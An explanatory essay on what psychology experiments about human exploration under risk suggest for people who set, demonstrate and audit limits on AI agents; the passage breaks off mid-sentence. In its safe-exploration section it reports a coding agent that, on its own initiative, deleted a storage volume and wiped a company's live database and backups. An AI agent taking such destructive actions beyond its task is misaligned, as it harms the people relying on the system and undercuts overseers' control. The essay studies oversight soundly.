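# What experiments on human exploration show about overseeing exploratory AI agents

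## Exploration, downside risk and the three tasks of an overseer

Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn what it does, even though the immediate outcome may be worse. Exploitation means choosing the option with the best record so far. A diner explores by trying a new restaurant and exploits by going back to a favourite. AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a command line or a robot arm, face the same choice both during training and while they work. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn anything new, but those actions will sometimes do damage. Its overseers are the people who set, show or check the limits on what it may try. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people explore, and the habits they have found may also appear when people set limits for an AI agent.

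### The bandit task

Laboratory studies usually model this choice with the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A person picks repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) used a two-machine version called the Horizon Task. Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points, varying around an average that stays fixed throughout a game, and one machine always has the higher average. The experimenters dictate the first four plays to control what the player knows. The player then makes either one or six free choices.

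Suppose the left machine has averaged 60 points over three plays, and the right machine gave 56 in its only play. A player with one free choice should take the left machine, but a player with six should try the right one first. Scores in this task commonly land 8 points above or below a machine's average, so the right machine's true average could easily be 64. Trying it appears to give up 4 points, but if its average is 64, the five remaining choices would earn about 20 points more there than on the left machine. If the right machine proves worse, the player goes back to the left one, having lost a few points.

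People seem to explore in two ways. Directed exploration is seeking out the uncertain option because there is more to learn from it. Random exploration is variability in choice, which sometimes lands a person on the option that looks worse. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, put both into one formula. Without its term for a general preference for one side of the screen, the formula is:

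p(choose right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A·ΔI) / (√2·σ)))

ΔR is the right machine's average payout so far minus the left machine's, here −4. ΔI is 1 when the right machine is less familiar. A is the information bonus, the number of points a player is in effect willing to give up to learn, and σ is the noise in the decision. With no bonus and a noise of 2 points, the player tries the right machine about 20% of the time. Raising the noise to 8 points increases this to 41%, an example of random exploration. Adding a bonus of 6 points while keeping the noise at 2 increases it from 20% to 67%, an example of directed exploration.

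Among the 65 students whom Wang and Wilson analysed, both the bonus and the noise were larger when six choices remained than when only one did. The two also seem to have partly separate sources in the brain. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* used magnetic stimulation to link that region to directed exploration but not to random exploration. But when Wang and Wilson secretly gave each player the same games twice and compared the choices, they found that at least 14% of the apparently random variation was a repeatable response to what the player had seen, with a margin of error from about 5% to 29%.

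Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell which choices are exploratory. Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015) reviewed research on people and animals in *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff*. They concluded that exploration and exploitation are points on a continuum, and that whether a choice counts as one or the other depends on the level at which an observer looks. For example, a diner who orders an unfamiliar dish at a favourite restaurant is exploring the menu but exploiting the restaurant.

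### When later gains cannot repay a loss

A bad draw in the Horizon Task loses a few points, which later choices can earn back, so exploration is more valuable when more choices remain. Whether exploring is worthwhile also depends on downside risk, which is the chance and size of bad outcomes, including irreversible ones.

If every play of the right machine also had a 2% chance of ending the game with no payout, each test would put the player's remaining choices at risk. With six choices left, worth about 60 points each, the player would risk about 360 points, for an expected loss of about 7 points on top of the 4 already given up. With 100 choices left, the player would risk 6,000 points, and the expected loss would be 120. Having more choices left still makes information more valuable, but it also increases the loss if the game ends. The risk also grows with repeated plays, and six plays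 of the right machine would carry an 11% chance of ending the game.

Mehlhorn and colleagues cite evidence that animals respond to dangers of this kind, foraging less as the risk from predators rises. Other harms are permanent even though the agent can carry on working. If an agent destroys the only copy of a customer's records, for example, nothing it achieves later will bring them back.

### The safe exploration problem

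*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is an early and influential statement of the problem for AI. It defines safe exploration as ensuring that an agent's exploratory actions do not have harmful or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. In its example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The worst result in a video game is a lost score, but in the real world an agent can destroy itself or get trapped in a state it cannot leave.

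Common exploration methods had no means of avoiding danger. One of them picks an action at random now and then, and another treats every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. These correspond roughly to random and directed exploration in humans. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which option is safer. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers.

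Today's agents mostly run on large language models, and their exploration happens first in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes that "the policy can only improve on trajectories it has already sampled", where the policy is the model's way of choosing actions and a trajectory is one attempt from start to finish. Developers therefore have a reason to encourage variety, because a model cannot learn a good solution it never tries. However, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that attempts that stray too far from the model's current behaviour make training unstable.

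Agents continue to explore while they work. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes a basic loop in which the model looks at the situation, chooses a tool and how to use it, sees the result and chooses again. Any step in unfamiliar surroundings may be partly a test, but agents often skip the harmless tests. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games, asked them only to explore for up to 100 steps, and measured the share of important places, objects and rules they discovered. Open models trained only to complete tasks explored narrowly and repetitively. Rewarding models for the share they discovered led to broader exploration and better results on later tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar habit in a test with simulated tools, where all 19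 open-weight models typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figures may not carry over to current agents.

An agent that does too little safe exploration, such as reading documentation, can end up doing more of the dangerous kind, such as running a command to find out what it does.

Something close to this happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided on its own to delete a storage volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this single call removed the live database and its backups and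 caused a 30-hour outage. The cloud host later restored the data, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent deleted the volume to learn something. It seems to have acted on a wrong guess, which looks more like exploitation from the agent's side. The difference matters little to the overseer, because either way an agent tried an action whose effects it did not understand.

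### Specifying, demonstrating and auditing

An overseer can limit exploration before, during or after an agent's training, and doing so involves three tasks. A coding agent that runs into a credential error, as one did at PocketOS, can illustrate all three.

Specifying means drawing the exploration boundary, which separates what an agent may try freely from what it may try only after asking and what it may not try at all. The overseer might write that the coding agent can run any command on the test copy, must ask before deleting a storage volume, and must never touch the live system. Ideally, the options the agent may try freely match the safe set, which contains the options that, on current evidence, will almost certainly stay above an agreed safety threshold.

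Amodei and colleagues accepted that hard-coded limits work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, as when a robot helicopter is programmed to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. But they doubted that anyone could list every possible failure of an agent running a power grid. Software tools raise a similar problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a census of 98,291 registered tools whose safety labels were common but too coarse to show what a given call would do. In the paper's own experiments, small models were trained to ask for confirmation before risky actions. Models that had never seen safety labels tied this habit to particular tool names and lost much of it when the tools were new.

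Asking first also has drawbacks. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent may need to make too many exploratory moves for a person to check, or make them too fast for a person to judge. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds. An agent could ask only when it matters, but then it must already be good at judging which actions are risky.

Demonstrating means showing the agent how to explore safely. An engineer could record a session in which they meet the same credential error, check which system the credential belongs to, read the host's documentation, try a fix on a disposable volume and ask a colleague before touching anything shared. Developers can train the agent on such recordings. Amodei and colleagues argued that demonstrations can reduce the need to explore and provide a baseline from which the agent may stray only a limited distance.

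Auditing means checking afterwards what the agent tried. An auditor of the coding agent reads the log of its commands and marks each run as acceptable or not. *AutoSpec* gives two clear cases, a safe run that only reads files and an unsafe run that deletes the folder holding a user's login keys. The auditor also needs to notice near misses, which are events that could have caused harm and by luck did not, such as a deletion command that failed only because the agent lacked permission.

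### Calls for psychology in AI oversight

All three tasks depend on human judgement about risk and uncertainty, and AI researchers have been asking psychologists for help with human judgement for some years. Irving and Askell (2019) made the first prominent appeal in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They proposed experiments in which people play the AI systems, so that researchers could study the human side of a safety method before the technology was ready. Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges the winner. They touched on exploration only indirectly, when they hoped that inaction would usually be a safe fallback for an uncertain system. Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out an exception, that a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely just stop.

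Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that now has its own research agenda on the subject. The agenda, *Cognitive Science*, asks how to correct for systematic errors by the people who rate AI outputs, and how people can audit AI systems that may be working against them. It warns that auditors will struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine, and that they will often be reading unfamiliar code. None of the problems it lists concerns how people explore under risk. The closest is whether people who can question a stronger model choose the most informative questions.

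In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues issue a "call to arms" to cognitive scientists, whose field, they write, has so far had little influence on how companies build the most advanced AI systems. They ask what AI should be aligned to, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how AI changes people's values, and what human feedback really measures. Exploration is again missing, apart from a remark that people stop searching once they find something good enough. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a related position paper also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, comes a little closer to the topic. It lists limited attention and limited counterfactual reasoning among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and an overseer needs both attention and counterfactual reasoning to spot a near miss.

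Most of the link between laboratory exploration and oversight is inference, because people in a bandit task choose for themselves and bear their own losses, whereas an overseer writes rules, gives examples or reads logs about an agent's choices. The laboratory measures are also weak at telling individuals apart. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave 175 people three standard bandit tasks twice, six weeks apart. The consistency of individual scores for directed exploration between the two sessions was only 0.30 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect, and a person's score on one task was a poor guide to their score on another. Group averages were more consistent, repeating well in two of the three tasks. Bandit experiments can suggest which errors overseers as a group are likely to make, but they give an employer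 little basis for choosing the engineer who will set the most sensible limits.

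## How people search when one bad outcome ends the round

In most bandit experiments, a player who chooses badly loses a few points and carries on. In *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments* (Schulz, Wu and colleagues, 2018), any result below a safety threshold ended the round, and the player lost both that result and every remaining choice. Options close together on the screen gave similar rewards, so players could judge options they had never tried.

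Similarly, when an agent might try an action that resembles ones that have already gone well, the overseer often has to decide how far to trust the resemblance.

### Predicting the payoff of an untried option

In a standard bandit task, playing one slot machine reveals nothing about the others. In the first experiment by Schulz and colleagues, by contrast, players chose among 21 positions on a line, numbered from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5, and payoffs rose and fell smoothly along the line. A player who found a high payoff at position 3 could therefore expect another at 3.5, but had learned almost nothing about position 9.

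Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for making such predictions. It uses all the results so far to calculate two numbers for every position, a best estimate of the payoff (the mean) and a measure of how far off that estimate might be (the standard deviation). Near a tested position, the mean is close to the observed result and the standard deviation is small. Far from any tested position, the mean is close to a default value and the standard deviation is as large as it was at the start.

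The method needs an assumption about how quickly similarity fades with distance, which takes the form of a formula called a kernel. Schulz and colleagues used this one:

correlation = exp(−d² / λ)

Here d is the distance between two positions, and λ, the length scale, sets how quickly payoffs become less similar as that distance grows. The first experiment set λ to 1, so the correlation between payoffs is 0.78 at half a unit apart, 0.37 at one unit and 0.02 at two. If results contain no noise, testing a position reduces the uncertainty half a unit away by 37%, but by only 7% one unit away.

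### A rule for exploring safely

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used such predictions to build SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best option while avoiding results below a threshold. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern could be painful. A clinician can start with a pattern that the patient tolerates and move gradually to similar ones, but cannot try patterns at random. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* later extended SafeOpt to handle several safety limits at once, for tuning robots.

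Schulz and colleagues used a version of SafeOpt that puts bounds three standard deviations above and below each option's estimated mean payoff. An option counts as safe if its lower bound is at or above the threshold. Among the safe options, the algorithm looks for maximisers and expanders. A maximiser might be the best option, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any option. An expander could show that further options are safe. To find expanders, the algorithm treats an option's payoff as equal to its upper bound and counts how many new options would then qualify as safe. A maximiser can also be an expander. SafeOpt tries whichever maximiser or expander has the most uncertain payoff.

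Suppose the threshold is 50 and there are three options. B and C are neighbours, and A is far from both.

| Option | Mean | Deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Chance of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 5 | 55 | 85 | 99.997% |
| B | 80 | 12 | 44 | 116 | 99.4% |
| C | 69 | 6 | 51 | 87 | 99.9% |

B has the highest mean, but its lower bound of 44 keeps it out of the safe set, even though it has about a 99.4% chance of being safe. A and C are both in the safe set, and SafeOpt picks C because its payoff is more uncertain than A's.

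The result at C then changes the prediction for B. Suppose the two payoffs have a correlation of 0.8 and there is no noise. Whatever C pays, the deviation at B shrinks from 12 to 7.2. If C pays the expected 69, B's mean stays at 80, its lower bound rises to 58.4, and B joins the safe set. B's mean falls by 1.6 points for each point C pays below 69. If C pays 64, B's lower bound is 50.4, just enough to join, but if C pays 60, the bound is back at 44 and B stays out. The chance that C pays 64 or more is about 80%. By choosing C over A, the player gives up one point on average for a good chance of adding B to the safe set, and B may pay about 10 points more than A on every later choice.

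The method needs at least one safe option to start from, and it can leave good options permanently out of reach. If unsafe positions separate two peaks, a player on one peak may have no safe way to gather evidence about the other. Sui and colleagues therefore measured SafeOpt against the best option an algorithm could reach by safe steps, rather than the best option overall. They also noted that overly conservative bounds slow the search considerably.

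Using three deviations is a convention, and the 99.9% safety it implies holds only if the model's assumptions are right. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt-type algorithms used a rule of thumb like this, often two deviations, and so lost the mathematical guarantee of safety. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind their summary, notes that these rules have worked in practice but can lead to safety violations. A valid bound requires a limit on a technical measure of the payoff function's irregularity, and engineers cannot yet work out that limit from what they usually know. Fiedler and colleagues proposed using a limit on how fast payoffs can change between neighbouring options instead, which engineers can sometimes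 derive from physics, but both approaches require someone to judge how similar two options are.

### Two experiments with a threshold

For Experiment 1, Schulz and colleagues recruited 61 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played nine rounds of up to ten choices, using a slider to select one of the 21 positions. A red line marked the threshold, and every round began with one position already shown to be above it. The researchers split the players into six groups and placed the line so that 55% to 80% of positions were unsafe, depending on the group. They did not tell players the percentage.

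In Experiment 2, 62 players searched an 11 by 11 grid of tiles with payoffs from 0 to 100. Everyone played five rounds with a threshold of 50 and five with no threshold, and a label showed which kind each round was. Players again had up to ten choices per round, and each round started with a visible tile worth more than 50.

People scored better than chance in both experiments, and they usually lasted longer than they would have by choosing at random. To see what guided them, the researchers identified which options were safe, maximisers or expanders at each choice. They then used logistic regression to estimate how being in each group changed the odds that a player would pick an option. The regression gives each group a weight, and a weight of zero means no effect.

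| Group | Experiment 1: weight | Experiment 1: odds multiplied by | Experiment 2: weight | Experiment 2: odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set | 0.85 | 2.3 | 1.85 | 6.4 |
| Maximisers | 0.82 | 2.3 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Expanders | −0.44 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 1.1 |

Players favoured options that were safe and options that might be the best, but they barely tried to expand the safe set. Being an expander reduced an option's odds of being chosen by about a third in Experiment 1 and raised them by only 14% in Experiment 2. In the example above, players like these would probably stay with A and never find out whether B was safe.

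The negative expander weight in Experiment 1 may not be reliable. *Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016) had already reported two very similar experiments. The numbers, sexes and average ages of the participants match exactly, so these are almost certainly the same people. In that analysis, the expander weight was 0.12 in the first experiment and 0.03 in the threshold rounds of the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. It seems fair to conclude that people paid little attention to expanders, but not that they avoided them. Other results changed more between the two reports. In 2016, the weight on maximisers in the grid's threshold rounds was only 0.23, and players in those rounds lasted no longer than random choosers.

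The 2016 report also fitted decision trees, which describe a choice as a series of yes-or-no checks. In the first experiment, people seemed to check whether each option was safe and then look for the highest payoff among those that passed. On the grid, which was harder, the best tree contained only the safety check.

### Maximising the chance of being safe

Schulz and colleagues also tried to predict each individual choice, using four possible rules:

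- The upper confidence bound rule scores an option by its mean plus a multiple of its deviation, so uncertainty makes the option more attractive.
- The lower confidence bound rule subtracts that multiple, so uncertainty counts against the option.
- The probability-of-improvement rule scores an option by its chance of beating the best result so far.
- The probability-of-being-safe rule scores an option by its chance of paying at least the threshold.

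In the example, an upper confidence bound with a multiple of one scores B at 92 and A and C at 75 each, so a player using it would choose B. The probability-of-being-safe rule picks A. It would switch to B only if B's mean rose above 98, because B is much more uncertain than A.

In rounds with a threshold, the probability-of-being-safe rule predicted choices better than the other three in both experiments. No rule stood out in rounds without a threshold. Players therefore seem to have chosen differently when a bad result could end the round. How far they generalised from one tile to another did not change measurably, which suggests they learned about the grid in much the same way in both kinds of round.

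Even the best models scored no more than about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. None of the four rules combined the threshold with a preference for higher payoffs, though the weights on maximisers suggest that people wanted both safety and higher payoffs. An option with a high mean is also more likely to be safe, so the winning rule may have done well partly because it resembles a mixed rule that the researchers did not test.

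It is less clear how much players generalised in Experiment 1. A simpler model that learned about each position separately predicted their choices as well as the Gaussian process did when both used the probability-of-being-safe rule. Players stayed so close to positions they had already tried that they had little need to generalise. Yet the typical player's fitted length scale was 4.43, when the true value was 1. Taken literally, this means players treated positions two units apart as having a correlation of 0.41, when the real figure was 0.02. Players with longer fitted length scales also scored worse. An overseer who made the same mistake would treat an agent's success with one action as stronger evidence about a loosely similar action than it is.

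### The level of risk and the effect of a threshold

In Experiment 1, neither people's scores nor the distance between their successive choices changed noticeably as the share of unsafe positions rose from 55% to 80%. Schulz and colleagues suggested that the mere presence of a threshold might make people equally cautious at every level of risk.

The evidence for this is weak. Each group had only about ten people, and the correlation of 0.06 between risk level and score is compatible with a true value from about −0.19 to 0.31. Each player also saw only one level of risk and was not told what it was, so they had nothing to compare it with. Experiment 2 could not resolve this because it compared a threshold with no threshold and did not vary how many tiles were unsafe.

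More surprisingly, people in Experiment 2 scored higher in the rounds with a threshold. Without one, they tended to jump away from the good tile they had been shown, and their payoffs dropped sharply on the first choice and did not improve significantly over the rest of the round. With a threshold, they avoided the early drop and made modest gains over the round. A limit on exploration can apparently help people by preventing searches that are unlikely to improve their scores in the time available.

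But the design favoured caution. The starting tile was always worth more than 50, so staying near it was an easy way to do well. Schulz and colleagues also pointed out in their 2016 report that the threshold rounds excluded payoffs below 50, which raises the average even for someone choosing at random. This may explain some of the difference in scores, rather than better choices.

### Were the players too cautious?

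Whether people were wrong to ignore expanders depends on how much they could have earned by using them, and with only ten choices they had little time to benefit. The results therefore do not establish that people explore too little when a mistake can end the round. The 2016 report lists the short rounds and fear of falling below the threshold as possible explanations.

In the 2018 paper, the researchers took the model that combined a Gaussian process with the probability-of-being-safe rule, fitted it to each player, and simulated it playing the same task. In the threshold rounds of Experiment 2, the model explored more than people did. Its score fell on the second choice and then rose faster than people's, but passed theirs only at about the ninth choice. In a longer round, the extra exploration might have been clearly worthwhile.

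In Experiment 1, the players outscored the model and completed more full rounds, so being more cautious than the model did not hurt them. Outscoring the model does not show that they played as well as possible, because the model reproduced the players' own tendencies, including some randomness in their choices, and was not designed to play optimally. Schulz and colleagues used SafeOpt only to classify the options and did not report how many points it would have earned.

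In the earlier example, the better choice depends on how much harm a failure does. Someone with ten choices left who stays with A can expect about 700 points. Someone who moves to B and stays there has about a 99.4% chance of earning around 800 and a 0.6% chance of getting nothing, for an average of about 795. If only points matter, B is better, and SafeOpt is too cautious in excluding it. If an unsafe result also did harm outside the game, avoiding B would become worthwhile once that harm was equivalent to about 15,000 points, more than 20 times what the player could earn from A.

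The stakes in the experiments were much lower. Players received $1 for taking part and a bonus of up to $1, so losing one of the nine rounds in Experiment 1 cost them at most about 11 cents. They may have avoided the red line mainly because the instructions told them to. If so, the experiments tell us more about how people follow a rule about unacceptable outcomes than about how they weigh a serious loss.

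### The Balloon Analogue Risk Task

Schulz and colleagues saw a parallel with the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a widely used test of risk-taking in which people also tend to stop early. *Burst Beliefs* (De Groot, 2020) reviews the test and its problems. A player inflates an on-screen balloon one pump at a time, and each pump adds 5 cents to a temporary account. The player can bank the money at any point, but loses it if the balloon bursts. In the most commonly analysed version, the bursting point is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 128, though players do not know this.

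Someone who plans to make k pumps will earn this much per balloon on average:

average earnings in cents = 5 × k × (128 − k) / 128

The best plan is to stop at 64 pumps, which earns 160 cents per balloon. People typically average between 26 and 35 pumps. Stopping at those points would earn between 104 and 127 cents, or 65% to 79% of the maximum.

These averages exaggerate people's caution. They leave out balloons that burst, which tend to be the ones that people pumped most. Repeated clicking is also tiring, and a player who banks the money after 30 pumps never learns that the balloon would have survived 90. De Groot describes a version that removes these problems by having players choose the number of pumps in advance, inflating the balloon automatically, and always showing where it would have burst. In two studies of this version, players averaged 58.5 and 61.9 pumps, although nobody had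 told them that 64 was best. Much of what looks like a dislike of risk in the standard task therefore seems to come from the clicking and the missing feedback.

Mistaken expectations also affect how people play. In a study included in *Establishing Construct Validity* (Steiner, 2021), Steiner and Renato Frey inflated 100 real balloons with a bicycle pump and found that most burst around a typical size. Players seem to expect the same on screen. In a reanalysis of earlier data, most people's estimates still fitted this pattern after 30 balloons whose bursting points were spread evenly. Steiner and Frey then gave 772 people one of four versions of the task, each with balloons that could take no more than 64 pumps. Players came closer to the best stopping point when the balloons burst around a typical size, partly because the best stopping point was then 25 to 28 pumps instead of 32, which was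 nearer to where players tended to stop.

A low number of pumps can have several causes. In *Catastrophizing and Risk-Taking*, the model that best explained people's choices had separate measures for their initial belief about when a balloon would burst, how fast they learned, their willingness to take risks and the randomness of their choices. Two people could both stop at 30 pumps, one because they disliked risk and the other because they expected the balloon to burst at 35. Similarly, in the threshold experiments, a player might ignore an expander out of caution or because they doubted that neighbouring tiles were alike. Fear and uncertainty can also change how people explore, apart from what they believe about the payoffs.

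The balloon task is also an imperfect comparison for safe exploration. *Exploration is associated with socioeconomic disparities in learning and academic achievement* describes a similar task in which players who pump more learn more about the balloons' limits but run a greater risk of bursting them. An expander offers information at very little risk. Someone reluctant to pump a balloon further might still willingly test an option that is almost certainly safe, if they understood what it could reveal.

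### Longer rounds and the overseer's position

Later studies have used longer rounds, but low payoffs did not end them. *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* and *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* gave people 25 choices per round on an 8 by 8 grid. In the balloon task, *Beyond risk reduction* varied the danger for each player by giving them a block of balloons that could last up to 128 pumps, then a block that could last no more than 32. But players can explore in only one direction, by pumping more, so the task cannot show whether people would use a safe option to learn about its neighbours.

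A direct test would keep the threshold, lengthen the rounds, and vary the share of unsafe options and the penalty for choosing one. No such experiment seems to have been published. It would be especially useful for AI oversight because an agent may work for months, and ignoring expanders (options that could show other options to be safe) could add up to a large loss over thousands of choices.

Overseers who behaved like the players would approve actions that had already gone well and rarely ask for tests that could safely show which other actions are acceptable. For example, an overseer might ban a coding agent from deleting any volume, even though the agent could learn what the command does by deleting an empty one in an isolated account. Demonstrations by equally cautious people might teach the agent to treat harmless but untried actions as forbidden. These are inferences, because none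 of these experiments asked anyone to set limits for someone or something else.

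## How losses, fear and uncertainty change exploration

The players in the threshold experiments mostly stayed close to options that had already paid well. They may have disliked losing, disliked variable payoffs, distrusted unknown odds or focused on the worst possible outcome. These attitudes are easy to confuse, but they can lead to opposite choices, and some can make a person explore more.

### Four attitudes to a bad outcome

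Suppose a player must choose between two slot machines. Machine A pays 40 points a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Machine B pays 12 points 95% of the time and takes away 28 points the other 5%. Both average 10 points per play. The player can read B's odds on a label but has had to estimate A's from a few plays.

| Attitude | What counts against a machine | Machine A | Machine B | Choice |
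|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Losses, which count double | Average of 10 | Average of 8.6 | A |
| Risk aversion | Spread of payoffs | Standard deviation of 17.3 | Standard deviation of 8.7 | B |
| Ambiguity aversion | Unknown odds | Estimated odds | Stated odds | B |
| Sensitivity to the worst outcomes | Average of the worst 10% | 0 | −8 | A |

Counting losses double is fairly realistic. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss weight of 1.85 for 27 people.

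Small changes to the game separate the attitudes further. If the player received an extra 28 points whatever happened, neither machine could produce a loss, so a loss-averse player would no longer prefer A, but a player who cares about the worst outcomes still would. If A also had a label stating its odds, an ambiguity-averse player would no longer prefer B, but a risk-averse player would still prefer it.

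The last row of the table uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of a chosen percentage of outcomes, counted from the worst. In 100 typical plays of machine B, the worst ten are five losses of 28 points and five wins of 12, so the CVaR at 10% is −8. At 20% it rises to 2, which is better than A's 0, so the player would switch to B. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. At the other extreme, the minimax rule compares only the worst possible outcomes, so it rejects B no matter how rare the loss is.

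Unlike the probability-of-being-safe rule from the threshold experiments, CVaR depends on how bad the worst outcomes are as well as how likely they are. If B's rare loss were 2,800 points instead of 28, its chance of staying above zero would still be 95%, but its CVaR at 10% would fall to −1,394.

### Searching more when there is something to lose

Several experiments have found that people explore more when losses are possible, although a dislike of losses might be expected to make them explore less. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, reanalysed choices by 198 people from a large research competition. Each problem offered a safe option with a fixed payoff and a risky option with either a high or a low payoff. Players made 100 choices per problem, and every result counted towards their earnings.

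The researchers measured exploration by how often players switched between the two options. Overall, 63% of players switched more in problems with only losses than in problems with only gains, and 35% did the reverse. The difference was small on any single choice. It was largest early on and had reversed by the 62nd choice. In earlier studies that let people sample options for free before making one real choice, the possibility of losses increased sampling by 25% to 29%.

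People who explored more under losses were not noticeably more loss-averse. In problems that mixed gains and losses and offered a safe gain, they took the risky option 49% of the time, compared with 44% for people who explored more under gains, a difference within the margin of error.

A simple rule predicted players' choices much better than models based on loss aversion. Players tended to repeat a choice after a result at least as good as the previous one, and to switch after a worse one. Under this rule, winning 3 points after winning 5 counts as a loss, and losing 3 after losing 5 counts as a win. In the fitted model, the average chance of switching started at 63% after a worse result and 42% after an equal or better one.

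People can switch often without trying to learn anything, so we can infer little from this measure about why they explored. In *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017) used the Horizon Task, which separates information-seeking from other reasons for choosing an unfamiliar machine. They analysed data from 34 people, who each played 160 games in which they won points and 160 in which they lost points. Directed and random exploration both increased when people had six choices left instead of one, and each increase was similar for gains and losses.

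Losses made players choose the less familiar machine more often, even when they had only one choice left and couldn't use what they learned. In the simplest analysis, this difference was only just significant (p = 0.046 on a one-sided test). In a fuller model, the probability that players gave uncertain options a larger bonus under losses was 98.7%.

Krueger and colleagues traced this preference to what players expected before they started. Suppose a player expects to lose about 40 points a play and gives that expectation the same weight as one observed result. The player has lost 60 points in a single play on one machine and an average of 60 points over three plays on another. The player's estimates are then −50 for the first machine and −55 for the second, so the less familiar machine looks better. If the same numbers were gains, the estimates would be 50 and 55, and the more familiar machine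 would look better.

The players favoured the unfamiliar machine more when losses were larger, as this account predicts. Prospect theory, the best-known theory of how people value gains and losses, predicts the reverse in this task.

In *Framing the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off*, Danwitz, Hosch and von Helversen (2024) found a similar pattern with ten options. Their simulated loss-averse players explored less when every option lost points, because doubling the weight of losses turns a 5-point difference between two options into a 10-point one, which makes players more likely to choose the better option. The 62 real players instead switched most when they could only lose. In that condition they overestimated the options they had not chosen, whereas they underestimated them when they could only win.

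Danwitz and colleagues concluded that people explored too much under losses. But relative to what was available, players still scored better under losses than under gains, where they tended to settle for mediocre options. They did best when gains and losses were mixed.

Unlike Lejarraga and Hertwig, they also found that people who appeared more loss-averse in a coin-toss game increased their switching more under losses (a correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect). But the cautious choice in that game also had a much smaller spread of payoffs, so the game could not distinguish loss aversion from risk aversion.

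Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 among 27 people, using a one-sided test. In their four experiments, 159 people learned which of two symbols was more likely to bring a reward or less likely to bring a punishment. They explored more when learning from punishments. They also explored more, and did worse, when choosing between two rewarding symbols if one had also appeared in a choice about punishments. Raising the stakes from 1 to 25 Taiwan dollars strengthened this effect, and a drug that blocks some dopamine receptors removed it.

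However, Lin and colleagues counted any choice of the option with the lower estimated value as exploration, so some of the exploration they measured was probably error. The result suggests that a bad experience with an action in one setting can disrupt people's judgement of it in another. An engineer who once caused an outage with a deletion command might misjudge the same command in a harmless test environment, though no one has tested this.

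### When people search and when they hold back

Differences between the tasks may explain why players were more cautious in the threshold experiments. In a game with only losses, a player can find a smaller loss only by searching, and can go back after finding a worse option. Players in the threshold experiments started with a safe option, and searching for another was dangerous.

Whether a loss has already happened may also matter. Danwitz and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Chin and colleagues in which people could stay at a familiar location, return to an earlier one or try a new one nearby. People explored less when trying to avoid possible losses, but more when experiencing losses.

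Concern about the worst outcome can also either increase or reduce exploration. As Lejarraga and Hertwig point out, someone following the minimax rule has to discover the worst outcome of each option before choosing. This is a reason to search thoroughly when looking has no consequences, but if the only way to look is to try the option for real, the search could cause the outcome the person fears. A worried overseer might therefore want an agent to run more tests in an isolated copy of a system and fewer on the live one.

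*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* found that people tend to avoid uncertainty when overall uncertainty is high, even if exploring does not compete with earning rewards.

None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time, so this explanation of why people sometimes search and sometimes hold back is an inference. Still, it suggests that an overseer's reaction to a risk may depend on whether they already have a safe alternative.

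### A separate fear system

Most learning methods combine rewards and punishments into one score, so a large enough gain can cancel out an injury. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed that people also have a fear system that records punishments separately.

Their model has two parts. The main system learns how good each action is in each situation, counting both rewards and punishments. The fear system learns only how much punishment to expect in a situation, and it pushes towards withdrawal. The model combines them like this:

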